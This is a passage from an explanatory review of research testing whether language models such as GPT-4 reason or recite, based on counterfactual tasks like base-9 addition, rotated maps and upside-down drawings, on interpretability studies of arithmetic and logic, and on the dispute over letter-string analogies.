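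In the code-running task, GPT-4 had to predict what a program would print. The programs came from HumanEval, the benchmark that Baidu's ERNIE later reproduced almost in full. Wu and colleagues removed each program's description and gave it an uninformative name, so that GPT-4 would have to follow the code. They scored only the 113 cases in which Python and ThonPy give different results. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy. GPT-3.5's fell from 54% to 10.6%, but it passed only about a quarter of the comprehension checks, which makes its result much harder to interpret.

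The writing task was to complete a program from a description. On the 53 problems whose standard solution fails in ThonPy, 82.5% of GPT-4's attempts worked in Python and 40.5% in ThonPy. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 93.3% in Python and 64.9% in ThonPy. The full set of 164 problems includes many for which an ordinary Python solution works in both languages, and there its single-attempt score fell less, from 87.4% to 68.2%.

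In the logic task, a model reads some premises and decides whether a conclusion is necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. If all corgis are mammals and all mammals are animals, then all corgis are animals. By the same reasoning, if all corgis are reptiles and all reptiles are plants, then all corgis are plants. The researchers prompted the models to use no common sense or knowledge of the world. One researcher rewrote 81 problems by hand to make the premises false, and another checked the rewrites.

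GPT-4's 98.8% on the original problems probably overstates its logical ability. Wu and colleagues had chosen problems where GPT-4 considered every premise true and its opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer, so it could have answered correctly from what it already believed. Its 82.7% on the rewritten problems is more informative, and is far above the roughly one-third expected from guessing. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model might be able to swap the original words back in and solve the familiar version, and they could not find a good way to prevent this.

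The grammar task was to find the main subject and verb of a sentence. In Wu and colleagues' example, "They think LMs are the best" (LMs are language models), the answer is "they" and "think". In an imaginary English that puts the verb first and the subject last, the sentence becomes "Think are the best LMs they", and the answer stays the same. Wu and colleagues tried all five alternatives to the normal order of subject, verb and object.

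With step-by-step prompting, GPT-4's average across the five rearranged word orders was only 7.4 points below its score on normal English, compared with 22.4 points when it answered immediately. The gap shrank partly because step-by-step prompting lowered GPT-4's score on normal English from 88% to 76%, so this is a weak exception to the pattern. Claude is a better exception because, with or without written steps, it scored higher on every rearranged order than on normal English, although it never got more than 65% right.

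### Chess, SET and music

For chess, the models had to decide whether a short sequence of opening moves was legal. The changed version swaps the starting positions of the knights and bishops. In ordinary chess, White can start by moving a knight to f3. After the swap, neither knight can reach f3 on the first move, but one can reach e3. A player who knows how the pieces move only has to remember the new starting positions.

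GPT-4 named the new starting squares correctly every time, but its accuracy on the openings fell from 87.8% to 53.6%. With 400 openings, 53.6% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. MIT News' *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* makes the same point about the models in general.

Half of the openings were legal only in ordinary chess and the other half only in the variant, so a model that judged them all by the normal rules would have got every one wrong in the variant. GPT-4 got some right, so it wasn't simply applying the normal rules. Its score is more consistent with losing track of the position, or with giving nearly the same answer every time.

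In the card game SET, each card has a color, a shape, a shading and a number of symbols, and each of these attributes has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every attribute, they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues changed the rule for number, so that exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number of symbols. They first asked the models to find all three cards on a board of twelve, but even GPT-4 succeeded only 15% of the time under the normal rule. In the main test they therefore gave the models two of the cards and asked for the third.

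When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it found the third card every time under the normal rule and 61% of the time under the new one. Answering immediately lowered its score under the new rule to 21%, but it still scored 100% under the normal one. Picking one of the other ten cards at random would be right 10% of the time.

But the new version of SET is harder. Normally the first two cards determine the third. If they show two green open ovals and one green solid diamond, the third must be three green striped squiggles. Under the new rule it could be one or two green striped squiggles, and the player has to check which card is on the board. Part of GPT-4's 39-point drop may come from this extra step.

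The music tasks are less useful because GPT-4 wasn't very good at the originals. In one, it had to say where to put the fingers to play a chord on a guitar or ukulele. Retuning a string changes the answer. A player gets a C from a normal guitar's A string by pressing it at the third fret, but leaves the string open if it is tuned to C. GPT-4 got 42.5% of the chords right on a normal guitar and 20.4% on a normal ukulele. It averaged 17.3% on the retuned guitars and 10.2% on the retuned ukuleles.

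The melody task was to name one of the first seven notes of a well-known tune in a given key. The fourth note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star", for example, is G in C major and E flat in A flat major. GPT-4 scored 64.3% in C major and 44.9% in the other keys. PaLM-2 scored 19.6% and 19.3%, but this small gap is not a good sign, because the model was poor at the task in every key.

### Directions on a rotated map

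GPT-4's biggest drop was on the seemingly easy task of locating objects in a room. The prompt describes the room, such as a kitchen with a coffee machine on the north side, a microwave on the south side and a fridge on the west side. The prompt then defines the four directions as coordinates, and the model has to give each object's position.

By default, north is (0, −1), toward smaller values of *y*, as in most image software, where *y* increases down the screen. If the kitchen measures 500 by 500 units, the coffee machine belongs near (250, 0), the microwave near (250, 500) and the fridge near (0, 250). Rotating the directions by 180 degrees makes north (0, 1) and west (1, 0). The coffee machine and the microwave then swap places, and the fridge moves to about (500, 250).

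GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 98 of 100 rooms under the default directions, but in only 9 after the rotation. Random placement would be right about 17% of the time, so the lower score suggests a consistent mistake, such as leaving objects where they would normally go. GPT-4 scored 71% when only north and south swapped places, and between 13% and 24% on the other four changes.

The comprehension check was weak here because it asked the model for the coordinates of the four directions, which the prompt had just given. GPT-4 could get its perfect score by copying the new directions, so the score doesn't show that it understood what they implied for the furniture.

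PaLM-2 did much better. It scored 84% with the default directions, 95% with north and south swapped, 80% with east and west swapped, and 91% after a 180-degree rotation, but only 38% when the directions were rotated by 90 or 270 degrees. Swapping opposite directions or rotating by 180 degrees only changes the signs of some coordinates, while rotating by 90 or 270 degrees also puts north and south on the horizontal axis. PaLM-2 could apparently handle changed signs but not exchanged axes. This is real but limited flexibility, from a model that did worse than GPT-4 on most of the other tasks.

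### Drawings that are not upright

The drawing task is the closest to Bubeck's unicorn test, in which he took GPT-4's drawing as a sign that it had grasped the concept. People who know what something looks like can usually imagine it upside down, so Wu and colleagues asked the models to draw 100 objects upright, flipped upside down, and rotated by 90 and 180 degrees. They took the objects from several emoji categories, including animals, food and places, and picked ones that seemed easy to draw with code.

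Bubeck's unicorn was drawn in TikZ. Wu and colleagues tried TikZ and two other drawing systems, but they used Processing, a programming language for graphics, because it gave the best results. They told the models not to use commands such as "rotate", because a model could otherwise have written code for an upright picture and added one line to turn it. As a comprehension check, they also asked for a straight line at the top of each picture. If the line moved to the right place, the model had understood the instruction.

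Suppose the task is to turn a simple house upside down on a canvas 400 units high, with positions measured down from the top. The tip of the roof is at 140, and the walls are a rectangle 80 units high whose top edge is at 200. The tip has to move to 400 − 140 = 260. The top edge of the walls moves to 400 − 200 − 80 = 120, because the old bottom edge is now at the top. Each step is easy, but the model has to do this for every window, door and chimney, and it can't look at the result.

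Before grading, the researchers turned the pictures back the right way up so that an unusual angle would not make them harder to recognize. Four people then judged whether each picture showed the right object. They accepted 86% of GPT-4's upright drawings, 51% of the upside-down ones, 47% of those rotated by 90 degrees and 52% of those rotated by 180 degrees. GPT-4 moved the line correctly in 99% of the upside-down pictures and 87% of the pictures for each rotation.

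A separate image-recognition program, CLIP, had to match each drawing to one of the 100 objects. Its accuracy fell from 53% for upright drawings to between 26% and 33% for the others. Because CLIP had learned mainly from photographs, Wu and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 240 of the drawings and found that they matched 84% of the time.

The drawings failed in two ways. Sometimes GPT-4 moved the line but left the object as it was, as with a house and a penguin. In other cases it turned the object but drew it badly. Its upright unicorn was recognizable, while its turned unicorns were simpler and harder to make out. The scores for objects with and without a natural right way up help to separate these failures:

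| GPT-4's drawings accepted (%) | Upright | Upside down | Rotated 90 degrees | Rotated 180 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with a right way up | 93.1 | 44.0 | 21.3 | 41.2 |
| Objects without one | 76.2 | 58.0 | 69.8 | 63.3 |

Failing to turn an object that has no right way up does not lower the score, so the drop of 6 to 18 points in the bottom row mostly reflects worse drawings. The drop in the top row is much larger, up to 72 points. These were the objects that GPT-4 drew best when they were upright, so the most likely reason is that it often did not turn them.

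GPT-3.5 and Claude drew much worse in every position. GPT-3.5 fell from 46% on upright drawings to 5–8% on the rest, partly because more of its code was invalid. The results also depended on the prompt's wording. Wu and colleagues wrote two versions and gave each model the one with which it placed the line more accurately. Using the other version cut GPT-4's accuracy on the line by more than 20%.

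These results weaken the argument from the unicorn without refuting it. GPT-4 knew what parts a unicorn has and where they go in the usual pose, but it could not reliably use that knowledge to draw one in a different position, though about half of its turned drawings were recognizable. A person with a good concept of a unicorn might also make mistakes when writing coordinates for an upside-down one without seeing the picture, and Wu and colleagues did not give the task to people.

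Reading drawing code may be easier than writing it. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024), most models gave the same answers to more than 80% of questions about a picture's code after the picture had been moved or rotated. Consistent answers were not necessarily correct, since one small model, Gemma-1.1-2B, was 92% consistent but only 27% accurate.

### Some of the ability transfers

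Wu and colleagues concluded that language models "may possess abstract task-solving skills to an extent" but often also rely on "narrow, non-transferable procedures". GPT-4's results support the first claim, because it usually did much better than chance under the new rules. It got 39% of base-9 sums right, which it could not have done by guessing or by adding in base 10, since the base-10 answers were all wrong. It must have adapted its method at least some of the time.

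The size and consistency of the gaps are evidence that the models relied partly on methods that worked only for the usual version of each task. If GPT-4 had been using one general method for addition, its score should not have fallen by 60 points when the base changed. Wu and colleagues attribute the gaps to overfitting, meaning that the models had learned the usual version of each task too specifically. They also found that worked examples narrowed the gap in addition but did not close it.

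Hao Peng of the University of Illinois, who had given the researchers feedback, told MIT News that the models' ability to solve unseen tasks was "perhaps far more limited than anticipated by many". That is a reasonable reading of the chess and direction scores, but less so of the logic scores. Mitchell concludes that if a model's success depends largely on memorization, people cannot count on the model when a task differs from those in its training text.

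The results are also a problem for the argument in the "Sparks" paper, which rested on the range of things GPT-4 could do. Nearly all of those successes came under the usual rules, and Wu and colleagues showed that such successes can make an ability look much more general than it is. The size of this effect depends on whether the changed tasks and the originals were equally hard, which is doubtful for the drawings and false for SET.

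## Why performance fell when the rules changed

Wu and colleagues attributed the drop in GPT-4's scores to overfitting. But the changed rules were also less common than the usual ones, sometimes harder, and new to a model that had seen no solved examples. Each possible cause would produce a different pattern in the scores.

### Rarity

Programmers often use base 8 and base 16, while hardly anyone uses base 9 or base 11. If rarity matters, models should do better in bases 8 and 16, and all four models did when they answered immediately. GPT-4 got 82.3% in base 8 and 63% in base 16, compared with 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Step-by-step prompting weakened the pattern. GPT-4's score in base 8 fell to 60.2%, not much better than the 56.5% it now got in base 11.

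Rarity may also explain why GPT-4 performed best on the changed map when only north and south were swapped. Several popular graphing programs measure *y* upward instead of downward, so GPT-4's training data probably included both arrangements.

The guitar results are weaker evidence. Drop-D tuning, which lowers the thickest string from E to D, is popular in heavy metal, and GPT-4 did better with it than with any other altered tuning. But with step-by-step prompting, it got only two more of the 120 chords right in drop-D (25.8%) than in a much less common tuning that raises the A string to B (24.2%).

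Wu and colleagues had to judge how common each rule was because they could not see the training data. They point out that rotated drawings, for example, are probably online. If so, performance could drop even more under rules that a model has never seen.

### Distance from the usual rule

A changed rule can also be more or less similar to the usual one. Bases 9 and 11 are the closest to base 10, yet the models found them the hardest, so in arithmetic a base's familiarity mattered more than its closeness to 10. For guitars and ukuleles, Wu and colleagues report that accuracy generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. One exception was the smallest change to the guitar, raising the lowest string by one semitone, on which GPT-4 scored only 12.5%.

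They found better evidence in the logic task. They used the problems in their original form, before anyone had made the premises false. Most of the premises agreed with common sense, but some were impossible to judge, such as a claim about whether a certain John can cook popular party food. They asked each model whether it considered each premise and the conclusion true, false or uncertain. Then they used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to see which features of a problem predicted a correct answer. It fits an equation of the form

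ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …,

where *p* is the probability that the model solves the problem and each *x* is a feature. The features were the number of premises, the shares of premises that the model considered true, false and uncertain, and whether its opinion of the conclusion matched the correct answer. A positive *b* means that the feature made success more likely.

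All four models did better when more of the premises were true and worse when more were false or uncertain. If they had reasoned only from the premises as stated, their beliefs about those premises would have made no difference. They also did better when their opinion of the conclusion matched the answer, which suggests that they sometimes judged the conclusion directly and ignored the premises.

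GPT-4 did better on problems with true premises, but those problems could be easier for some other reason, such as simpler wording. However, its score also fell when the researchers made the premises false and kept the logic the same. Together, these results make a good case that distance from the real world, as the model represented it, made the problems harder.

### Harder tasks

Some of the changed tasks may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, usually written A, and numbers in base 9 tend to be longer because it has one digit fewer. Wu and colleagues concede both points and doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists.

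Base-9 answers are barely longer than base-10 answers, though. When two two-digit numbers are added, the total has three digits 60% of the time in base 10 and 61% in base 9. Carrying is a more serious concern. The researchers left out sums with the same answer in both bases, so every base-9 sum in the test needed at least one carry. But about three-quarters of all two-digit sums in base 10 also need one, and GPT-4 got 98.2% of its base-10 sums right. Carrying itself cannot have been much of an obstacle, so difficulty explains little of the 60-point gap.

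The need for an extra step could explain much more of the gap in the melody task. A musician who has to name a note of "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may first recall the note in C major and then shift it. If GPT-4 did the same and got the shift right about 70% of the time, its accuracy would drop from 64.3% in C major to about the 44.9% it scored in other keys.

Wu and colleagues reply that relying on this method may be a sign of overfitting to the usual key, since a model could store the melody as a series of steps in a scale and start from any note. That seems too strict, because musicians often recall a melody in one key and then shift it to another. Shifting notes correctly into any key is a general skill, even if the melody was memorized in only one.

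### Sixteen worked examples

In the main experiment, GPT-4's prompt described the new rule but included no solved problems. For addition, Wu and colleagues also tested prompts with up to 16 sums and their worked solutions. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent on two-digit sums.

| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
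| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 2 | 99.1 | 67.0 | 99.9 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 8 | 99.7 | 85.8 | 100.0 | 79.6 | 83.5 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

One example almost closed the gap in base 8, and 16 examples closed it. In base 9, the gap shrank from about 60 points to 11.5. A single example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16, possibly because these bases use letters as digits and one sum contains only a few of them.

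These results show that GPT-4 could add in base 9, even though it had scored only 38.6%. Worked solutions in a prompt do not change a model's weights, so GPT-4 must already have had what it needed to follow the procedure on new sums. When it had only a description of the base, it often failed to find or carry out that procedure. This is still a weakness, because someone who understands addition should be able to work out the procedure without being shown worked solutions.

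Wu and colleagues emphasize that a considerable gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16. They thought more examples were unlikely to close it because the gains were leveling off. That prediction is reasonable for base 9, where going from eight examples to 16 added only 2.6 points, but less so for base 11, where it added 7.3. They acknowledge that they can never rule out a prompt that would close the gap. They ran this experiment only on addition, so it is unclear how much examples would have helped with chess or the rotated map.

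### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and an anxious student can fail despite having it. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't refer to human knowledge. They think researchers readily accept that a language model can perform well without competence, but often forget that it can also fail despite having it.

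A competent model can fail a test for at least three reasons. First, the test may demand something besides the ability it is meant to measure. For example, a model asked which of two sentences is better English may choose wrongly even though it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Second, the model may not be able to do enough computation before it answers, which is why writing out the steps can turn failure into success. Third, one internal process may interfere with another. In small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, memorized answers can spoil the results even when a general method is present.

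Some of GPT-4's errors could be due to interference from the usual rules. For example, when the map was rotated by 180 degrees, GPT-4 may have kept using the usual directions. In the later dispute over puzzles with rearranged alphabets, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the errors to the added need to count. The scores from the original eleven tasks are not enough to tell which kind of failure occurred.

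Wu and colleagues suspect that people would also do worse under unfamiliar rules if they had to hurry, but not if they had ample time to think and revise. In their view, people have the competence to adapt but sometimes need time to show it. They acknowledge that their test may not have given the models an equivalent opportunity. However, they argue that the worked examples could count as one, and a sizable gap remained even with them.

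A similar comparison had already gone wrong in research on grammar. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, one group found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still lists this mismatch among the common problems in comparing people with models.

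### How people cope with unfamiliar rules

Wu and colleagues did not give their tasks to people, so their view of human competence is a hypothesis. Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025), in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*, describe research on how people learn and use unusual number bases as limited, so there is little evidence to test it against. They find that what people already know about numbers can interfere with a new system for years. For example, many children think 1/56 is larger than 1/6 because 56 is larger than 6. Base 10 also affects how adults add in their heads. *Decade effects in mental addition* reports that people are slower and make more mistakes when a sum crosses a multiple of ten.

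*The Role of Number Notation* (Krajcsi and Szabó, 2012) reports one of the few direct experiments. Hungarian students learned two invented base-4 notations with unfamiliar symbols. One worked by position, like ordinary numerals, and the other by repeating symbols, like Roman numerals. The students practiced the symbols with feedback and then chose the larger of two numbers. The researchers excluded six of the 30 students from the analysis for making too many errors of certain kinds, to make sure that the rest understood both notations.

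The other 24 could evidently use an unfamiliar system after some practice. But a student who read the positional numbers as base 10 would have given the same answers in this task, so the task is weak evidence that they understood base 4. The researchers also tested addition, which was harder in the positional notation than in the repeating one. They did not compare either notation with ordinary base-10 numerals, which would be needed to measure a human gap.

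Logic offers a better comparison because Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) gave the same new problems to people and models in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. Both were more likely to accept an argument as valid if its conclusion was believable. Another task used four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over D and 7, since only a D without a 3 would break it. Many people choose D and 3. They usually do better with an equivalent rule from everyday life, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

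Participants had to pick exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people did not do significantly better than that, and the models were generally more accurate. People who took longer did better, which fits the idea that they need time. However, even the slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules and were still close to it on the abstract ones. If most people can reason, then sensitivity to familiar content is not enough to show that a system lacks that ability.

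### Why the two scores rise together

Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores under the usual and changed rules mostly rose and fell together. If GPT-4 had only memorized the usual tasks, the two sets of scores would have little to do with each other. In the melody task, it named the first note correctly 87.5% of the time in C major and 70% in other keys. For the fifth note, the figures were 37.5% and 35%. Chords that were easier on a normal guitar tended to be easier on a retuned one, and models that did better at a task under its usual rule usually did better under the changed rule too.

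One explanation is that both versions draw on the same skill. Even the two-step method for melodies would produce this correlation, because a model has to recall a note before it can shift it. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks are still useful and that some of the models' reasoning transfers. They write that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". A model can use a general method for part of a problem and a memorized answer for the rest, or rely on memory more in some cases than in others.

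The map task is an exception, since GPT-4 did best with the usual directions and its score dropped the most when they changed. The researchers mention that the models may have different training data. They also cite an earlier finding that larger models sometimes rely more on their training data, and so do worse when a task contradicts it.

They also see a sign of memorization in how accuracy changed as sums got longer. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10, and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They argue that a problem's length would affect memorized answers less. But there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for most of the answers to have appeared in the training text. An unreliable general method would also cause a steep fall. If GPT-4 got each column of a base-9 sum right 62% of the time, it would get 38% of two-digit sums and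 15% of four-digit sums right, very close to its actual scores. The fit is worse for three digits, where this predicts 24% and GPT-4 scored 32.2%.

### Adding one to every answer

Scores alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, because different methods can produce the same answers. Researchers can examine how a model computes its answers if its developer has published its weights (the numbers it learned in training), which OpenAI had not done for GPT-4. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) examined smaller, public models on a changed task called off-by-one addition. The prompt gives examples such as 4+3=8 and 3+2=6, without stating the rule, and ends with an unsolved sum such as 1+0=. A model that uses ordinary addition will answer 1, while one that has picked up the extra step of adding 1 will answer 2.

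All six models tested learned to add the extra 1, and did so more reliably with more examples. Llama-3 and Phi-4 were almost perfect with eight examples. The correct answer never appeared among the answers in the examples, so the models could not succeed by copying one.

To find out how this worked, the researchers studied attention heads in Google's Gemma-2, a model with 9 billion adjustable numbers. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing. The experiment had three steps:

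1. Run the model on ordinary sums (1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=), which lead to the answer 6, and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the altered sums (1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=), which lead to 7.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the ordinary sums, and measure how far the answer moves from 7 back toward 6.

Let *D* be the model's internal score for 6 minus its score for 7. The effect of the replacement is

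*r* = (*D*<sub>replaced</sub> − *D*<sub>altered</sub>) / (*D*<sub>altered</sub> − *D*<sub>ordinary</sub>).

If replacing a head has no effect, *r* is 0. If it completely restores the preference for 6, *r* is −100%. For one head, *r* was −27%. After finding the heads that affected the answer, the researchers used the same method to find the earlier heads that supplied them with information.

They identified three groups of attention heads and proposed how the groups work together. When the model processes "1+1=", its early layers prepare the answer 2, but the next token is 3. One group attends from the answer back to the equals sign and detects the mismatch. At the last equals sign, a second group attends to the answers in the examples, retrieves this information and contributes the "+1". The third group, in the final two layers, then seems to combine everything into an answer.

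Ye and colleagues tested the second group by replacing the outputs of all six of its heads at once. With 16 examples, Gemma-2 normally got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. After the replacement, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing six random heads made little difference. The six heads were therefore necessary for the extra step but not for addition.

Six heads and three weaker ones together produced the "+1", each contributing only part of it. The researchers showed this by adding each head's output from off-by-one addition while the model processed a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where it should answer 3. Of the six stronger heads, one made the next number up more likely, another made all larger digits more likely, and the others made the original number or the one below it less likely.

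### The same heads in other tasks

The six heads also helped Gemma-2 with other changed tasks. Ye and colleagues tested the model on adding 2 instead of 1, answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one, and using a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet. Replacing the heads' outputs greatly reduced accuracy on all three. The model kept some ability on the multiple-choice questions and the cipher, so other parts of it must have contributed. The researchers found similar groups of heads in three other models, although one group was less distinct in Mistral.

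This is direct evidence of transfer. The model had a reusable way to infer a shift from examples and apply it to numbers or letters, which is hard to describe as recitation. But all these tasks involve a shift, and Ye and colleagues do not claim that the same heads could handle every kind of rule. They also admit that the heads they identified do not fully account for the behavior.

Base-8 addition, one of the tasks in the original study, shows how a useful mechanism can go wrong. Gemma-2 seemed to add in base 10 and then adjust the result. Three kinds of sum need different adjustments:

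| Digits in the right-hand column | Example in base 8 | Base-10 answer | Adjustment needed | Correctly adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up to 7 or less | 60 + 16 = 76 | 76 | None | 93% |
| Add up to 8 or 9 | 13 + 35 = 50 | 48 | Both digits | 16% |
| Add up to 10 or more | 25 + 16 = 43 | 41 | Add 2 to the last digit | 14% |

Even with 32 examples, Gemma-2 usually left the base-10 answer unchanged. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs, it never adjusted the answer. The model had apparently learned that it sometimes had to add something, but not when. A test with many sums that have the same answer in both bases would have made it look much better at base 8 than it was. Wu and colleagues left those sums out, but a correct answer still doesn't show whether a model carried in base 8 or corrected a base-10 answer by luck.

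GPT-4 may have done something different from Gemma-2. It was a much more capable model, and the examples that raised its accuracy to 99.9% in base 8 included the intermediate steps, while Gemma-2's examples gave only sums and answers.

### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

To do off-by-one addition, a model must already be able to add. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied that ability in four public models, including two versions of Llama-3, and found a much narrower ability. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and examined individual neurons, small units that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others.

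Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were needed for good results. Most of them responded to a simple pattern. One neuron in Llama-3 became active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made numbers in that range more likely. Others responded when, for example, the first number was even. No single neuron can solve 226 − 68, but many together can make 158 the most likely answer. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and place it between a proper algorithm and a memorized list of answers.

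They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy started at 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on problems to which the rule applied. It fell less on other problems. The remaining rules usually kept a model from failing completely. In another test, they used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons it depended on. Switching those off reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for unrelated rules. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), removing such neurons leaves many abilities other than arithmetic comparatively unharmed.

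A collection of rules about base-10 numbers would be of little use in base 9, which could help explain the gap in addition. But Nikankin and colleagues did not test other bases. Their models also treated numbers up to a certain size as single tokens, so the models could not easily add digit by digit. The researchers say that models that read each digit separately might behave differently. They also studied answers given without written steps, whereas GPT-4 wrote out its steps when it scored 38.6% in base 9.

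Their findings are compatible with those of Ye and colleagues, because a model can get an ordinary sum from many narrow rules and then shift it with a more general mechanism. An unfamiliar method also doesn't prove that a model lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a method should be judged by whether it works in new cases, not by whether people use it. A strange but general algorithm would meet that standard, while a table of memorized sums would not. The bag of heuristics falls in between, since it handles many sums that the model has not memorized but still makes mistakes on ordinary ones.

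### Truth and validity inside a model

Looking inside models can also help explain why true premises made logic problems easier. The regression could show only that truth and success were correlated. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) tested whether one affects the other. They asked ten public models to judge 1,280 short arguments, some with true conclusions, such as "some dogs are canines", and others with false ones, such as "some dogs are cats".

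Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B recognized every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one. For each model, the researchers then compared its average internal state when it called an argument valid with its average state when it called one invalid. The difference is a list of numbers, which they treated as a direction. They found another direction for true and false statements in the same way, and the two directions were quite similar. When they pushed a model's internal state in the direction for "true", it often changed its verdict on an argument from invalid to valid.

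This is evidence that a model's judgment of whether a conclusion is true can cause mistakes about whether the argument is valid. In Qwen2.5-32B, shifting the internal state toward the one typical of judging validity and away from the one typical of judging truth also reduced the problem. The model's average accuracy advantage when the conclusion's truth matched the argument's validity fell from 35 percentage points to 7, and overall accuracy rose slightly.

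Step-by-step prompting also cut this advantage, to about 10 points, but across the models as a whole it did not make the two directions significantly less similar. Bertolazzi and colleagues could not explain how the models overcame the confusion when they wrote out their reasoning. The researchers suspect that the confusion arises because most valid arguments in the training text have true premises, so models get little practice at distinguishing validity from truth.

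## 2022 to 2025: the dispute over analogies in rearranged alphabets

Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about why GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly on altered versions of a simple letter puzzle. Some think the models could not reason by analogy in unfamiliar conditions, while others think the alterations required counting, which the models were bad at.

### Letter-string analogies

Letter-string analogies are puzzles that ask how to change one string of letters in the same way as another. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter of the first string moved one place along the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter introduced these puzzles in the 1980s as a simple way to study how people apply what they notice in one situation to another. They require almost no knowledge apart from the order of the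 alphabet.

Letter-string analogies don't have a single correct answer. If a b c d changes to a b c e, someone who changes i j k l to i j k e has also followed a valid rule, which is to replace the last letter with *e*. Researchers count i j k m as correct because most people prefer it.

The alphabet can be rearranged so that the first 13 letters are x y l k w b f z t n j r q and the last 13 are a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

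If b f z t changes to b f z n, how should p d i c change? In this alphabet, *n* comes right after *t*, so the last letter has again moved one place along. The letter after *c* is *s*, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who used the usual alphabet might answer p d i d. This is a counterfactual task in Wu and colleagues' sense because only the order of the alphabet has changed.

### GPT-3 against 57 students

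Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter puzzles in the usual alphabet to GPT-3 and to 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Move the last letter forward | a b c d → a b c e |
| Move the first letter back | b c d e → a c d e |
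| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d e → a b c d e |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e |

In the simplest puzzles, the second string looks like the first but has different letters. Harder puzzles have one to three further differences, which Webb and colleagues call generalizations. The second string might have doubled letters (i i j j k k l l), run backward (l k j i) or consist of numbers.

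GPT-3 did better than the students overall. Its odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times theirs, which is like the difference between 64% and 50% accuracy. Most of this advantage came from the simplest puzzles. Both did worse as the number of generalizations rose, and they tended to do poorly on the same types of puzzle.

Webb and colleagues also invented a test called digit matrices, based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known visual reasoning test. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of digits with the last cell missing. In an easy one, the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 with a blank, and the answer is 6. GPT-3 beat the average score of 40 students on every type of problem, although one student got everything right.

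They concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, meaning it had acquired the ability without direct training on such problems. Their prompts contained no solved examples, and they had written the digit matrices themselves, so GPT-3 could not have memorized the answers. Its pattern of errors also resembled the students'. It could often apply a rule shown with letters to words, as in a puzzle where a b c changes to a b d and the second string is "cold cool warm".

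The letter-puzzle result has not held up as well as the others. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a replication with Mixtral-8x7B, a public model. They confirmed the findings on digit matrices and on analogies between stories, but Mixtral did not beat people on the letter puzzles.

### An invented alphabet and steps of two letters

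In *Response*, Hodel and West (2024) doubted that the letter puzzles were new to GPT-3. During peer review, Webb and colleagues had acknowledged that some web pages discuss such puzzles. ChatGPT produced examples when Hodel and West asked for them, but they called this evidence circumstantial because ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3.

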